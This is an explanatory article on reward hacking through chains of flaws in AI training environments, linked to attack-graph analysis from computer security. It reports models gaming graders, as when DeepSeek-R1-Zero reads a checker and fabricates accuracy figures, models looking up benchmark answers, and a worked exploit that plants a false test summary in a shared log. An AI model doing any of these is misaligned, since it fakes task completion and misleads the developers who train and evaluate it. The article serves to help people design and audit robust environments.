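# Reward hacks that chain several harmless-looking flaws in a training environment

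## Training environments, graders and chains of flaws

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to teach large language models to code, do office work and operate computers. When the score doesn't accurately measure whether the model did the task, the model can score well without doing it, and training then reinforces whatever it did instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many reward hacks exploit one simple mistake in the scoring. Others need two or more weaknesses in different parts of the training setup, none of which would have raised the score alone. These are harder to find, because people who check each part separately may all be right to approve it.

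### The parts of a training environment

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) reduces a training environment to a task, a place to act and a reward. The task is a written instruction, such as a request to repair a bug, together with the files it concerns. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with its own permissions and network limits. Code called the harness sets up the task, passes the model's commands to the sandbox and the results back, and starts the grading. The grader, which is a program or sometimes a second language model with a marking scheme, turns the outcome into a numerical reward.

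*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. The harness generates the input files and a private specification for grading. The model reads its instruction from a file, then issues commands for up to fifteen minutes, seeing the output of each before it chooses the next. It must save its results in one output folder, the only place the grader looks for a submission. That folder is a trust boundary, a point where one component accepts files that a less trusted one can influence. The grader then runs outside the sandbox, recomputes the right answer on hidden data, and passes or fails the work.

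Training needs many rollouts of the same task because the procedure works by comparing them. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used eight rollouts of each task and 256 rollouts for each update of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each rollout's "advantage" is its own reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Suppose one rollout earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Its advantage is 1 and each of the others has −1/7, so the update makes the actions in the successful rollout more probable and the actions in the others slightly less so. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

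That calculation doesn't depend on how the model got the reward, so one unearned success among seven honest failures gets the full advantage of 1. Bad habits can also spread quickly. In one training run described by Zhang and colleagues, a language model graded office tasks and penalised malformed commands too lightly. At step 93, one rollout received full reward although the system had rejected its commands 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, such rejections occurred in all 256 rollouts from that family of tasks, and in 94.3% of the trained model's turns.

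### Reward hacking

A reward hack is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended, regardless of the model's motives. NIST, the US standards agency, also judges solutions in tests of finished models by whether they violate the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the instructions explicitly said or what the model understood.

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives a simple example. A customer support environment rewards the model when a ticket changes from "open" to "resolved", so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. This hack needs only one flaw, which is that the grader checks the ticket's status but not whether the problem was solved.

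### The removal test

A flaw is a property of one component that gives the model more access or trust than the task needs. A chain is a set of flaws that together yield unearned reward, and removing any one of them stops the chain from working. Each flaw in a chain is a link, which can be described by what it requires and what it makes possible.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten benchmarks, points out that giving a sandbox unrestricted internet access may lead to no hack if nothing useful is online. A public file of answers is also harmless as long as the sandbox has no network access. When both flaws are present, the model can download the answers and use them to earn reward.

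According to NIST, Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions they were working on. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. The models could still search the rest of the internet, so we can't tell from the drop how much they still found elsewhere.

The removal test comes from computer security, where analysts also draw attack graphs, which show how the effect of one exploit supplies the precondition of another. CWE's *Chains and Composites*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "composite" for weaknesses that create a vulnerability only when all are present at once, so that eliminating any one prevents the attack. It reserves "chain" for a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. Wang and colleagues use "chain" more loosely, for flaws that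 combine, and the removal test makes that usage precise. CWE's *Composites*, another entry in the catalogue, says only that removing a weakness "eliminates or sharply reduces the risk".

Some flaws help a hack without being links in the chain, and the test distinguishes the two. In one of Thaman's tasks, the model had to prepare data, train a small classifier and report its accuracy. An automated checker verified that a report contained three decimal numbers and that a model file existed. In one rollout, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, read the checker's source code, made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. The submission passed every automated check, and only Thaman's separate recomputation on hidden data exposed the hack.

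The hack there needs only one flaw, the shallow check, because the same invented report would still pass if the source code were hidden. The readable source code also looks wrong, but it is not a link in a chain. Hiding it might well make the hack rarer, since a model that cannot see the checker has less reason to try, and training would then reward the behaviour less often.

A reviewer would not always object to the conditions that a reward hack needs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red with a reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. It left the first room and then stayed in a corner of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues note that the trap required all three of a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that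 saw raw pixels. The agent was not a language model, and animated flowers give nobody excess access, so this is not strictly a chain of flaws, but it does show how ordinary each ingredient can look.

### What resembles a chain

A long exploit can rely on a single flaw rather than a chain. Dharna and colleagues also describe a hide-and-seek experiment in a simulated world, in which the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, using it as a screen. This took coordination and many steps, but it exploited only the playing field's lack of an edge. The strategy ended after the researchers walled in the field and added a penalty for leaving it. Similarly, a language model might issue fifty commands to exploit a single writable file.

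An environment may also have parallel flaws, each enough for a hack on its own. Wang and colleagues built an auditing system, BenchJack, that wrote a working exploit for every benchmark in their study. A coding agent then patched the benchmarks, and the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. A real chain would have stayed broken after one repair. One could object that these benchmarks had a single deep flaw with many exploits, and Wang and colleagues do blame design choices such as running the model's code and the evaluator in the same process. Either way, the hack did not depend on what the patch removed. This matters in practice because a developer can break a chain by fixing whichever flaw is easiest, but has to fix every parallel flaw.

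The word "chained" can also describe linked tasks rather than linked flaws. Some of Thaman's tasks come in series of two to seven. In one series, the model finds a suspicious time window in a log, extracts identifiers from that window, and matches them to stored records. A model could cheat at any step by exploiting a single flaw.

### How developers review environments

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Specialised startups, data vendors and model developers' own teams make these environments, and software companies probably help with those around their own products. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. The interviewees said that robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. With so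 many suppliers, the person who configures a sandbox may never meet the person who wrote the grader.

Much of the checking is component review, in which someone checks the sandbox, the harness and the grader separately, each against its own specification. *NatureBench* (2026), a set of tasks drawn from scientific papers, went through separate reviews for paper selection, data acquisition, and the finished package with its container. For *POSEIDON* (2026), three auditors with research experience independently judged each environment against a written list of criteria, and an environment counted as fully valid only if it passed every one.

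Other routine checks do run the parts together, but only on honest or empty work. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) lists the usual ones: running the task in a sandbox, unit tests, reference solutions and expert review. *CodeMidas* (2026) runs each coding task in six fresh containers: two with the unfinished code, which must fail, and four with the reference solution, which must pass. These runs show that the grader rewards a correct solution and rejects the starting code, but they don't test how it scores anything else a model might submit.

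An environment can pass all of these checks and still contain a chain. A sandbox with network access conforms to its specification if the specification allows that access, and a grader conforms if it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Neither specification covers where the answers came from. CWE describes a related problem with automated scanners, in which one scanner may correctly report the first weakness in a chain while another correctly reports the weakness it leads to. Two reviewers of an environment could likewise each report a minor flaw without anyone connecting the two.

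In a whole-environment test, someone tries to obtain the reward without doing the task, using everything the model can reach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an adversarial agent that sought full reward with a wrong or insufficient solution, and *CodeMidas* runs adversarial rollouts after its container runs. Ghosh scripts the attempts and allows an environment to be released only if honest solutions score 1 and every scripted cheat scores 0 when run through the same harness as a model. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) is partly a whole-environment test. It runs the assembled environment and applies fixed rules across all five of its components, but it tests the grader on incomplete, malformed and untouched work rather than on attempts to cheat.

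Tests of the whole environment can miss chains, because a scripted cheat covers only what its author thought of and an adversarial agent finds only what it is able to find. Component review can break a chain without anyone noticing that there was one. Only one of the 30 questions in Wang and colleagues' checklist calls for an attack on the whole pipeline, but several others require that the model get no permission, file or network route beyond what the task needs. A reviewer who enforced these strictly would remove links that looked harmless. Chains may therefore call only for stricter specifications rather than a different kind of review.

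### Benchmarks as evidence

Evidence on this point comes mostly from benchmarks, because training environments are traded "largely behind closed doors", as Barber and Denain put it. Benchmarks have the same parts as training environments (a task, a sandbox, a harness and a grader), but the grader's output is used for a published score instead of an update to the weights. Barber and Denain found that the same environment can serve both purposes, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) treats the two uses as one problem.

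*Maco-RL* reports the same hack in training and in benchmark runs. Zhang and colleagues trained models on tasks modelled on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench for software repair and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. In both settings, models retrieved existing solutions from the environment instead of writing their own. This is only one project, and the hack needed only a single leak, but it suggests that benchmark hacks can also occur in training. Exploits constructed by an auditing tool are weaker evidence about training. They prove that a hack is possible but not that a model would find it in training, although a run with hundreds of rollouts per update gives the model many chances to do so.

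Each documented hack is therefore evidence about chains only if it passes the removal test, which checks whether each flaw needed the others or one would have been enough. If the chain was real, the next question is whether a stricter check of one component could have found it, or only an attack on the assembled environment. The repair that ended the hack helps answer both questions, because it shows which link the developers could remove and whether removing it was enough. The same questions apply to a small coding task and to the incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

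## How computer security assesses vulnerabilities in combination

Security engineers have studied combined weaknesses for decades, but in everyday practice they start by assessing each one separately. When someone finds a vulnerability in a product, it gets an identifier in a public catalogue (a CVE number) and usually a severity rating from 0 to 10. Any analysis of what it could do together with other vulnerabilities comes later. Two vulnerabilities in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, published in November 2024, are an example.

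### Two vulnerabilities in one firewall

A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the outside, and administrators configure it through a web page called the management interface. *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*, an advisory from the manufacturer Palo Alto Networks, describes a missing authentication check that let anyone who could reach the management interface over a network become an administrator without logging in. The company rated this login bypass 9.3, or critical. The company's *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS* covers a command injection, which lets a user pass commands to the operating system through an ordinary input. An administrator could use it to act as root, the account with unrestricted control of the machine. The command injection was rated 6.9, or medium.

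The command injection scored lower partly because the attacker already had to be an administrator. Palo Alto Networks also counted only damage to the system's integrity, presumably because an administrator can read the firewall's data and switch it off anyway. The login bypass gives an attacker that administrator access, and the company noted that the attacker could then exploit the command injection.

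The version lists in the two advisories happen to provide a removal test. PAN-OS 10.1, an older release of the firewall's software, had the command injection but not the login bypass, so an outsider without a password couldn't get root this way. Repairing only the command injection would also have prevented this, but the outsider could still have become an administrator and changed the firewall's settings. The pair is therefore a chain if the attacker wants root, but the login bypass alone is enough if the attacker only wants to reconfigure the firewall. An analyst has to specify the attacker's goal before applying the removal test, which is easier with reward hacks because the goal is always the unearned reward.

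The evidence that attackers used the two vulnerabilities together is strong but indirect. Palo Alto Networks saw attackers exploit the command injection from outside customers' networks. This required administrator access, which they could have gained through the other vulnerability or with a stolen password. Tenable, a security company, inferred from the descriptions that attackers might have chained the two. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

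The route also depended on how customers had set up their networks. An outsider could use it only if the management interface accepted connections from the internet. Scans by the Shadowserver Foundation still found over 6,600 exposed addresses after the advisories came out, down from 11,000 a week earlier. Both ratings fall to 5.9 when access is restricted to trusted addresses. Someone reviewing only the firewall's code or only a customer's network could not have seen the whole route. Restricting access doesn't strictly pass the removal test, because an attacker who takes over a trusted machine can still get through, but it was the only measure customers could take before a fix existed.

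### Severity scores for single flaws and for chains

The ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security response teams. The base score combines two groups of metrics. Exploitability metrics describe what an attacker needs, such as network access, privileges or a user's cooperation. Impact metrics describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk, because it leaves out current threats and the environment in which the vulnerable system runs.

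The guidance on impact limits which consequences an analyst should count. If a web server reveals the root password to anyone who sends it a certain request, the analyst should count only a loss of confidentiality, unless the attacker is known to have somewhere to enter the password. If the same leak occurs on a machine where the attacker already has an ordinary account, the analyst can assume that the attacker will log in as root, and should count losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This rule is sensible for rating one vulnerability, since almost any flaw would be critical if analysts could assume whatever else an attacker needed. But it means that the rating of a leaked password doesn't account for a login page that somebody else maintains.

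FIRST offers guidance for scoring chains, but no formal metric. If exploiting one vulnerability satisfies the preconditions of another, the analyst may give the combination the easiest exploitability values and the worst impact values among its members. In FIRST's example, one vulnerability does great damage but requires a local account, and a remote attacker can exploit the other with a user's help but does little damage. The combination can be exploited remotely and does great damage. The last column below shows the result of applying the same rule to the two firewall vulnerabilities.

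| | Login bypass | Command injection | Combined by FIRST's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges required | None | High | None |
| Impact on confidentiality | High | None | High |
| Impact on integrity | High | High | High |
| Impact on availability | High | None | High |
| Base score | 9.3 | 6.9 | 9.3 |

The combined score is the same as the login bypass's score, because CVSS already gave administrator access the highest impact values and has nothing higher for root. But the combination makes the command injection more urgent. Palo Alto Networks showed this outside the score by giving the medium-severity vulnerability the highest urgency level, which a customer who sorted repairs by score alone would have missed. The customer's choice of CVSS version would also have mattered. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the command injection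 as 6.9 (medium) under version 4.0 but 7.2 (high) under the older version 3.

An analyst can use the rule to rate a combination only after noticing it. A combination of two vulnerabilities in the same web page is easy to notice, but finding combinations in a network with hundreds of machines requires a systematic search.

### Attack graphs

*A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, by Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, gives the usual definitions: an attack path is a sequence of exploits in which each creates conditions for later ones, and an attack graph is all the possible paths together. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* proposed a program to find the attack paths that were most likely to succeed or required the least effort from the attacker. The program needed a database of common attacks broken into small steps.

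An analyst can build a simple one as follows.

1. List the conditions that hold at the start, such as "the attacker can reach this server" or "this folder is writable".
2. For every exploit, write down its preconditions and its effects.
3. Find an exploit whose preconditions all hold, add its effects to the list of conditions, and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. If the attacker's goal is now on the list, trace back from it and discard every exploit that doesn't contribute to reaching it.

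In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing analyze an example network with two servers. The attacker has four exploits and wants root access to the server that holds a database.

| Exploit | Requires | Makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| SSH overflow | The target runs SSH, a remote login service, and the attacker can reach it | Root on the target |
| FTP trust file | The target runs FTP, a file transfer service, with a writable home folder and a command shell | Logins to the target without a password |
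| Remote login | The target accepts logins without a password | An ordinary account on the target |
| Local overflow | An ordinary account on the target, and a vulnerable program there | Root on the target |

The shortest route uses the FTP trust file on the database server, then remote login, then the local overflow. An intrusion detection system watches traffic from outside and would raise an alarm at the remote login, but nothing monitors the connection between the two servers. The attacker can take over the other server with a stealthy version of the SSH overflow and carry out the same three steps from there. Jha and colleagues point out that ordinary users log in remotely for legitimate reasons, so remote login isn't a vulnerability. The graph includes it because of what it lets an attacker do next, and an analyst who listed only defects would have left it out.

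The result of the removal test again depends on the goal. The attacker needs the FTP trust file, remote login and the local overflow for any attack on the database server, but needs the SSH overflow only to avoid detection.

Before 2002, security teams mostly drew attack graphs by hand. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, considered this impractical beyond a hundred nodes and instead used a model checker, a program that takes a formal description of a system and tests whether a stated property always holds. Here the property is that the attacker never reaches an unsafe state, such as having root access on the database server. If the property fails, an ordinary model checker returns one counterexample, which is an attack. The researchers modified theirs to return every counterexample. Their graphs can also include events that nobody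 intends as an attack, such as user errors and failed connections.

The same notation works for a training environment. In the downloaded-answers example, network access and the public answer file are starting conditions, and downloading the file is an exploit that requires both.

### A probability for the whole graph

An attack graph shows whether an attacker can reach a goal but not how likely that is. *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2008) criticises CVSS for rating vulnerabilities in isolation and combines the individual ratings into a single figure for the network. Each exploit e has an individual probability p(e), the share of attackers who can and will carry it out once its preconditions hold. Its cumulative probability P(e) is the share of attackers who reach the exploit and carry it out.

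Two rules produce the cumulative figures. An exploit needs all its preconditions, so for conditions c₁ and c₂,

P(e) = p(e) × P(c₁) × P(c₂).

A condition needs only one of the exploits that can bring it about, so for exploits e₁ and e₂,

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

The subtraction avoids counting attackers twice if they succeed at both.

Their example is nearly the same two-server network. They give the FTP trust file a probability of 0.8, remote login 0.9, and each overflow 0.1. An attacker can get an account on the first server through the trust file and remote login, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or through the SSH overflow, with probability 0.1. Together these give 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748. From there, the trust file and remote login lead to the database server with probability 0.748 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The direct route from outside has probability 0.72, so the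 probability of reaching the database server by either route is about 0.87. Getting root there also requires the final overflow, which lowers the probability to about 0.087.

Wang, Islam and colleagues assume that success at one exploit is independent of success at any other, and leave removing that assumption to future work. The assumption matters even in their own example, where the attacker uses the FTP trust file against both servers. Somebody who can do this once can probably do it again. Suppose that each attacker either can always use the trust file or never can, and that the same is true of remote login. Every route to an account on the database server needs both, so an attacker who can't take the direct route can't go through the first server either. The probability of getting the account is then 0.72 instead of 0.87, and the final figure is 0.072.

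The rule can also underestimate how likely a chain is. Suppose one exploit, with a probability of 0.5, brings about two conditions that a later exploit needs together. The rule multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 0.25, but the correct figure is 0.5 because the two conditions always appear together. The same error could arise in a sandbox, where a single excess permission could easily supply several preconditions at once.

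Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the probability that a model exploits a chain changes as the model learns. Suppose a chain succeeds by accident in one rollout in a thousand. In an update with 256 rollouts of tasks where the chain is possible, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%, and over ten such updates it is about 92%. After the first success, training makes the behaviour more probable. A chain that would be a tolerable risk in a rarely attacked network might therefore be almost certain to appear in a long training run.

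### The smallest set of repairs

Jha and colleagues also ask which exploits a defender has to remove. They call a set of exploits critical if every path to the attacker's goal uses at least one of them, so removing the whole set leaves no path. Any one exploit in a single chain is a critical set, but when flaws form parallel paths, the set must include at least one exploit from each path.

Real systems have some attack paths that need several flaws and others that need only one. Suppose one path needs flaws A and B, another needs A and C, and a third needs only D. Fixing A and D blocks all three paths. Fixing B, C and D also blocks them, and each of those fixes is necessary if A remains, but this takes one more fix. A defender who fixes flaws in the order they are found may end up with the larger set of fixes. The smaller set isn't always better, since A might be a feature that users need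 while B and C are easy to change.

Checking a proposed set of repairs involves deleting the exploits it removes and seeing whether any path to the goal remains. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. Jha and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They suggest a greedy method that repeatedly removes the exploit that appears in the most remaining attacks. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but only by a limited factor, which is at most about 5.2 if no exploit occurs in more than 100 distinct combinations.

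This difficulty probably matters less for a single training environment than for a company network. Twenty suspected flaws give about a million possible sets of repairs, and a computer can check them all. Compiling the list of suspected flaws is harder than checking the sets.

### What attack graphs leave out

In *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) prove that their graphs are exhaustive, but only for attacks that are possible in the formal model. The graphs omit any vulnerability that nobody entered. According to a book chapter on InformIT, a later tool likewise finds every path only if the scan data are complete. Before November 2024, a defender's attack graph of a network behind a Palo Alto firewall would have shown no route through the login bypass, which the company itself learned of by investigating attacks.

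The description of the system can also be wrong. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that many methods assumed a correct list of which machines could reach which others. Defenders often get that list from a scanner, but a scan from one address tests only a few of a firewall's rules and can badly underestimate what an attacker can reach from another address. Analysts also had to enter the preconditions and effects of each attack by hand, which in one project took ten minutes to several hours per attack.

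Attack graphs also grow quickly. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four exploits, and further vulnerabilities and firewall settings to their small example, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. In a related experiment reviewed by Lippmann and Ingols, adding one machine and a few vulnerabilities raised the running time from five seconds to at least two hours. No system in their review had analysed more than 20 machines. Those figures are two decades old, and later tools handle far larger networks, but this kind of graph still grows quickly because each node describes the state of the whole network, and twenty yes-or-no conditions allow over a million states.

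Giving each condition its own node, as Wang, Islam and colleagues do, keeps the graph small. Such graphs usually rely on the assumption that an attacker never loses an ability once gained. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* criticises this assumption as unable to represent some real situations. In the two-server example, for instance, the SSH overflow shuts down the service it exploits, so nobody can use it on the same server twice. Similarly, a model in a sandbox that overwrites a file to fool the grader may lose something it needed for a later step.

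A training environment usually has few machines, so size is less of an obstacle than in a company network. Listing the exploits is likely to be harder, because a network analyst can start from a catalogue of published vulnerabilities, while a model with a command line can combine ordinary commands in ways that no catalogue covers.

### Counting unknown flaws

In 2010, Lingyu Wang, Jajodia, Singhal and Noel proposed a partial solution to the problem of vulnerabilities that defenders don't know about, called zero-days. They assume that any service on any machine might contain one, and count the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach the goal. If that number is at least k, the network is k-zero-day safe. Unrepaired known vulnerabilities don't add to the count, because the attacker can already exploit them.

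Suppose an attacker can reach only a web server, and only the web server can reach a database. If the two machines expose different programs, the attacker needs two zero-days and the database is 2-zero-day safe. If both expose the same SSH program, one zero-day opens both machines and the count falls to 1. A network therefore scores higher for running varied software as well as for having more barriers, and the metric doesn't require an estimate of how likely an unknown vulnerability is. Computing the exact number is hard for large networks, but checking whether it exceeds a small value such as 2 or 3 is manageable.

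The firewall case is a reason for some caution about counting each additional zero-day as a serious obstacle. Before the advisories, an outsider needed two zero-days to get root on an exposed firewall, one to become an administrator and another to get from administrator to root. Attackers apparently had both at the same time. Both were in the same management interface, and someone who studies one part of a program closely is well placed to find a mistake in another part. For a training environment, a count of 2 would indicate a greater obstacle if the flaws had to occur in components built by different people with different software.

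### Properties that fail when systems are connected

The attacks described so far all exploited a defect or excessive access. In 1987 and 1988 Daryl McCullough, a computer scientist working on military systems, showed that connecting two systems can create a leak even if each meets a strict definition of security.

The definition builds on noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system with secret users and public users satisfies noninterference if nothing the secret users do changes what the public users can see. McCullough studied a version for systems that behave partly at random. In that version, anything a public user sees must be possible no matter what the secret users have entered.

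His counterexample uses two machines that count messages, each of which satisfies the definition. Machine A receives secret messages from a user and sends secret messages at random. At some point it gives a public stop signal and announces whether the total number of secret messages sent or received so far is odd or even. An observer learns nothing about the user from the announcement, because one more random outgoing message would have changed the answer. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of giving it.

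Now suppose the two machines are connected so that A and B send their secret messages to each other, and A's stop signal stops both. If three messages pass between the machines and the secret user sends one more to A, then A counts four messages and reports "even", while B counts three and reports "odd". Without the user's message, the counts would be equal, so a public user who sees the two answers differ knows that the secret user has sent something. The random messages no longer conceal the secret user's activity, because B counts them too.

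Noninterference can be lost when systems are connected because it depends on what else could have happened. Connecting two systems rules out some of the possibilities that each had alone, and the security of each depended on those possibilities. By contrast, if a property of single runs, such as "this program never writes outside its own folder", holds for every input the program could receive, it still holds when some of those inputs come from another program. This assumes that the connection adds no channel that the analysis left out, such as a second program with permission to write the same files.

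Stricter definitions can make secrecy survive composition too. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, which requires a machine to be able to conceal a secret input even if a public input follows immediately. B fails this requirement because the stop signal might arrive directly after a secret message, before any random message could mask it. Connecting systems that satisfy restrictiveness produces a system that also satisfies it. John McLean later showed that the weaker definition also survives composition if information flows only one way, from one system into the next, and that feedback between them breaks it. In cryptography, Ran Canetti's universal composability, from 2001, guarantees that a protocol stays secure alongside any others, but protocols for some basic tasks can achieve it only with a trusted setup, such as a random string that all parties share.

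In the early 1990s, Abadi and Lamport worked out rules for reasoning about programs that are correct only under certain conditions. Each component guarantees something, assuming that its surroundings behave in a stated way. To conclude anything about the whole system, an analyst must show that the other components' guarantees cover each assumption and rule out certain kinds of circular argument.

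This second kind of failure is less surprising than McCullough's result, but it is probably more common in training environments. A grader might be guaranteed to give a reward only if all the tests pass, assuming the model cannot change the tests. If the sandbox's specification doesn't require it to protect the test files, both components can meet their specifications while the environment as a whole rewards cheating.

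The theory therefore somewhat supports the idea that stricter specifications could replace attacks on the whole environment. Reviewing components can be enough if the specifications state every assumption, the guarantees cover those assumptions, and the components interact only through the channels described. But each component's assumptions must still be compared separately with the other components' guarantees, and a reviewer who sees only the grader cannot do this. The comparison also has the main weakness of attack graphs, because it misses assumptions that nobody wrote down, just as the graphs miss vulnerabilities that nobody entered.

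## A worked example: a shared folder, an appended file and a lenient parser

In an invented coding environment, a model has to fix a bug in a small Python project. It can edit the project and run five visible tests. After it finishes, the harness runs twelve hidden tests and writes a log that ends with a summary line such as `RESULT passed=12 failed=0`. The grader reads the log and gives a reward of 1 if the summary shows no failures, and 0 otherwise.

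### Three properties with ordinary reasons

The model can write to the results folder, where the harness keeps its log. The developers use one sandbox template for a family of tasks, and in some of those tasks the model must write a report, which the harness collects from that folder. The bug-repair task has the same permissions because it uses the same template.

The harness appends to the log, `tests.log`, instead of overwriting it. Installation, build and testing all write to this file, so appending keeps their messages together for anyone investigating why a rollout failed.

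The parser, the part of the grader that reads the log, accepts the first line in the right format. Version numbers and warnings come before the summary, so the parser has to skip lines in other formats. It stops at the first match because a log that hasn't been tampered with contains only one.

A model can exploit the three flaws together by saving a file called `tests.log` in the results folder, containing the line `RESULT passed=12 failed=0`. The harness then appends its own messages and the true summary, which might show nine passes and three failures. The parser stops at the false summary, and the grader gives full reward for an unrepaired bug.

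Each property has a stricter alternative. The developers could give the model a separate folder, make the harness delete any old log before it starts, or make the parser reject a log with more than one summary. To rule out other routes, suppose the harness stops all the model's processes before testing, runs the repaired code under an account that can't write to the results folder, keeps the code's printed output out of the log, and always adds its own summary.

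| Model can write to the folder | Harness appends | Parser accepts the first match | What happens to a false summary | Reward without a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model can't save one | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | The harness deletes it | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | The model can't save one | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | The model can't save one | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model can't save one | 0 |
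| Yes | No | Yes | The harness deletes it | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | The parser finds two summaries and rejects the log | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The parser reads it and stops | 1 |

Only the last combination gives unearned reward. Each of the three rows above it removes one flaw, and the reward drops to 0, so the three flaws form a chain. The chain has three steps when written as preconditions and effects, like the exploits in an attack graph.

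| Step | Requires | Makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves a false summary | Write access to the results folder | A log that contains a summary before testing |
| The harness adds its messages | That log, and a harness that appends | A log with the false summary above the true one |
| The parser reads the log | That order, and a parser that accepts the first match | Full reward for an unrepaired bug |

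The model carries out only the first step. The harness and the parser carry out the other two in every rollout, whether or not there is a false summary. Exploiting a chain of three flaws therefore doesn't always take three clever moves from the model.

A close precedent in computer security is "symlink following", in which an attacker redirects a program to a different file by placing a link where the program is about to use a file. CWE lists it as a composite because it needs a predictable file name, inadequate permissions and a gap in timing all at once. Wang and colleagues found another precedent, a benchmark in which the model could write its own reward file before the grader did.

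### Three reviews that pass

The sandbox reviewer confirms that the model can write only to the project and results folders, has no network access, and can't read the hidden tests. All of this matches the specification. The results folder is empty when a rollout begins, so the reviewer sees nothing there that the model could damage or steal.

The harness reviewer runs the environment once with the reference solution and once with the unrepaired code. Both logs contain every message in the right order, as the specification requires. Each run starts in a fresh container without an old log, so appending to the file produces the same result as replacing it.

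The grader reviewer gives the parser 300 logs from earlier runs, including some with failed tests, long warnings and crashes. The parser finds the right summary in every log that has one, and the grader gives no reward for the rest.

A routine run of the whole environment wouldn't help either. The reference solution earns 1 and the unrepaired code earns 0. A model that does nothing also earns 0, because it saves no file.

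### Why the reviewers miss the chain

How serious the write access is depends on components outside the sandbox. A file in the results folder is harmless if the harness deletes it, but earns a full reward if the harness keeps it and the parser accepts it. The sandbox reviewer can't tell which will happen without reading the other components' code. Wang and colleagues therefore rate excessive permissions by what they make possible. In AgentBench, a benchmark with a set of database tasks, one container had administrator rights and a connection that controlled other containers on the host machine. The tasks needed neither. But the grader executed text that the model submitted, so a model could have used these permissions to take over the host. A reward hack didn't require them, because the executed text was enough to falsify the score, but their severity still depended on the grader's mistake.

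Another cause is that nobody is responsible for the assumption that connects the components. The grader is correct only if every summary in the log came from the harness. The harness specification requires it to preserve lines but not to check where they came from, and the sandbox specification doesn't mention the log. If someone had written the assumption down, a reviewer could have checked which component guaranteed it and found that none did.

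The parser tests also contained only honest output. None of the 300 logs had two summaries, so the tests couldn't distinguish a parser that accepts the first summary from one that requires exactly one. In their checklist, Wang and colleagues ask for adversarial cases in a scorer's tests and tell reviewers to ask of each input, "what if the agent controlled this?" A grader reviewer who followed this advice could have broken the chain without looking at the sandbox. But the parser's author might have objected that the log never contains two summaries, and the reviewer would have needed to know about the shared folder to answer.

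### Counting the combinations

Reviewers could check combinations of properties systematically. If they listed 12 properties that might matter, there would be 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take 11 hours to check and the triples about 37. With 24 properties, there would be 276 pairs and 2,024 triples.

Dividing this work by component would miss most of the combinations. If the sandbox, harness and grader each have four of the 12 properties, three reviewers who each checked every combination within one component would cover only 18 of the 66 pairs and 12 of the 220 triples.

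These counts overstate the difficulty, because in most combinations no property supplies what another needs. A reviewer could save time by starting with the files that pass between components and asking who can write to each one. In this environment, asking this about `tests.log` would lead directly to the chain. None of the three reviews included this question, which is about the connections between components.

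### How often the chain occurs by chance

A model in training can produce the combination by accident. Suppose 2% of rollouts save something in the results folder, usually the output of the visible tests. Of those, 1% save it as `tests.log`, with a summary in the accepted format that shows no failures, although the hidden tests would fail. The chain then succeeds in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of rollouts, or one in 5,000. This calculation doesn't require the two events to be independent, because the 1% is a share of the rollouts that saved to the folder.

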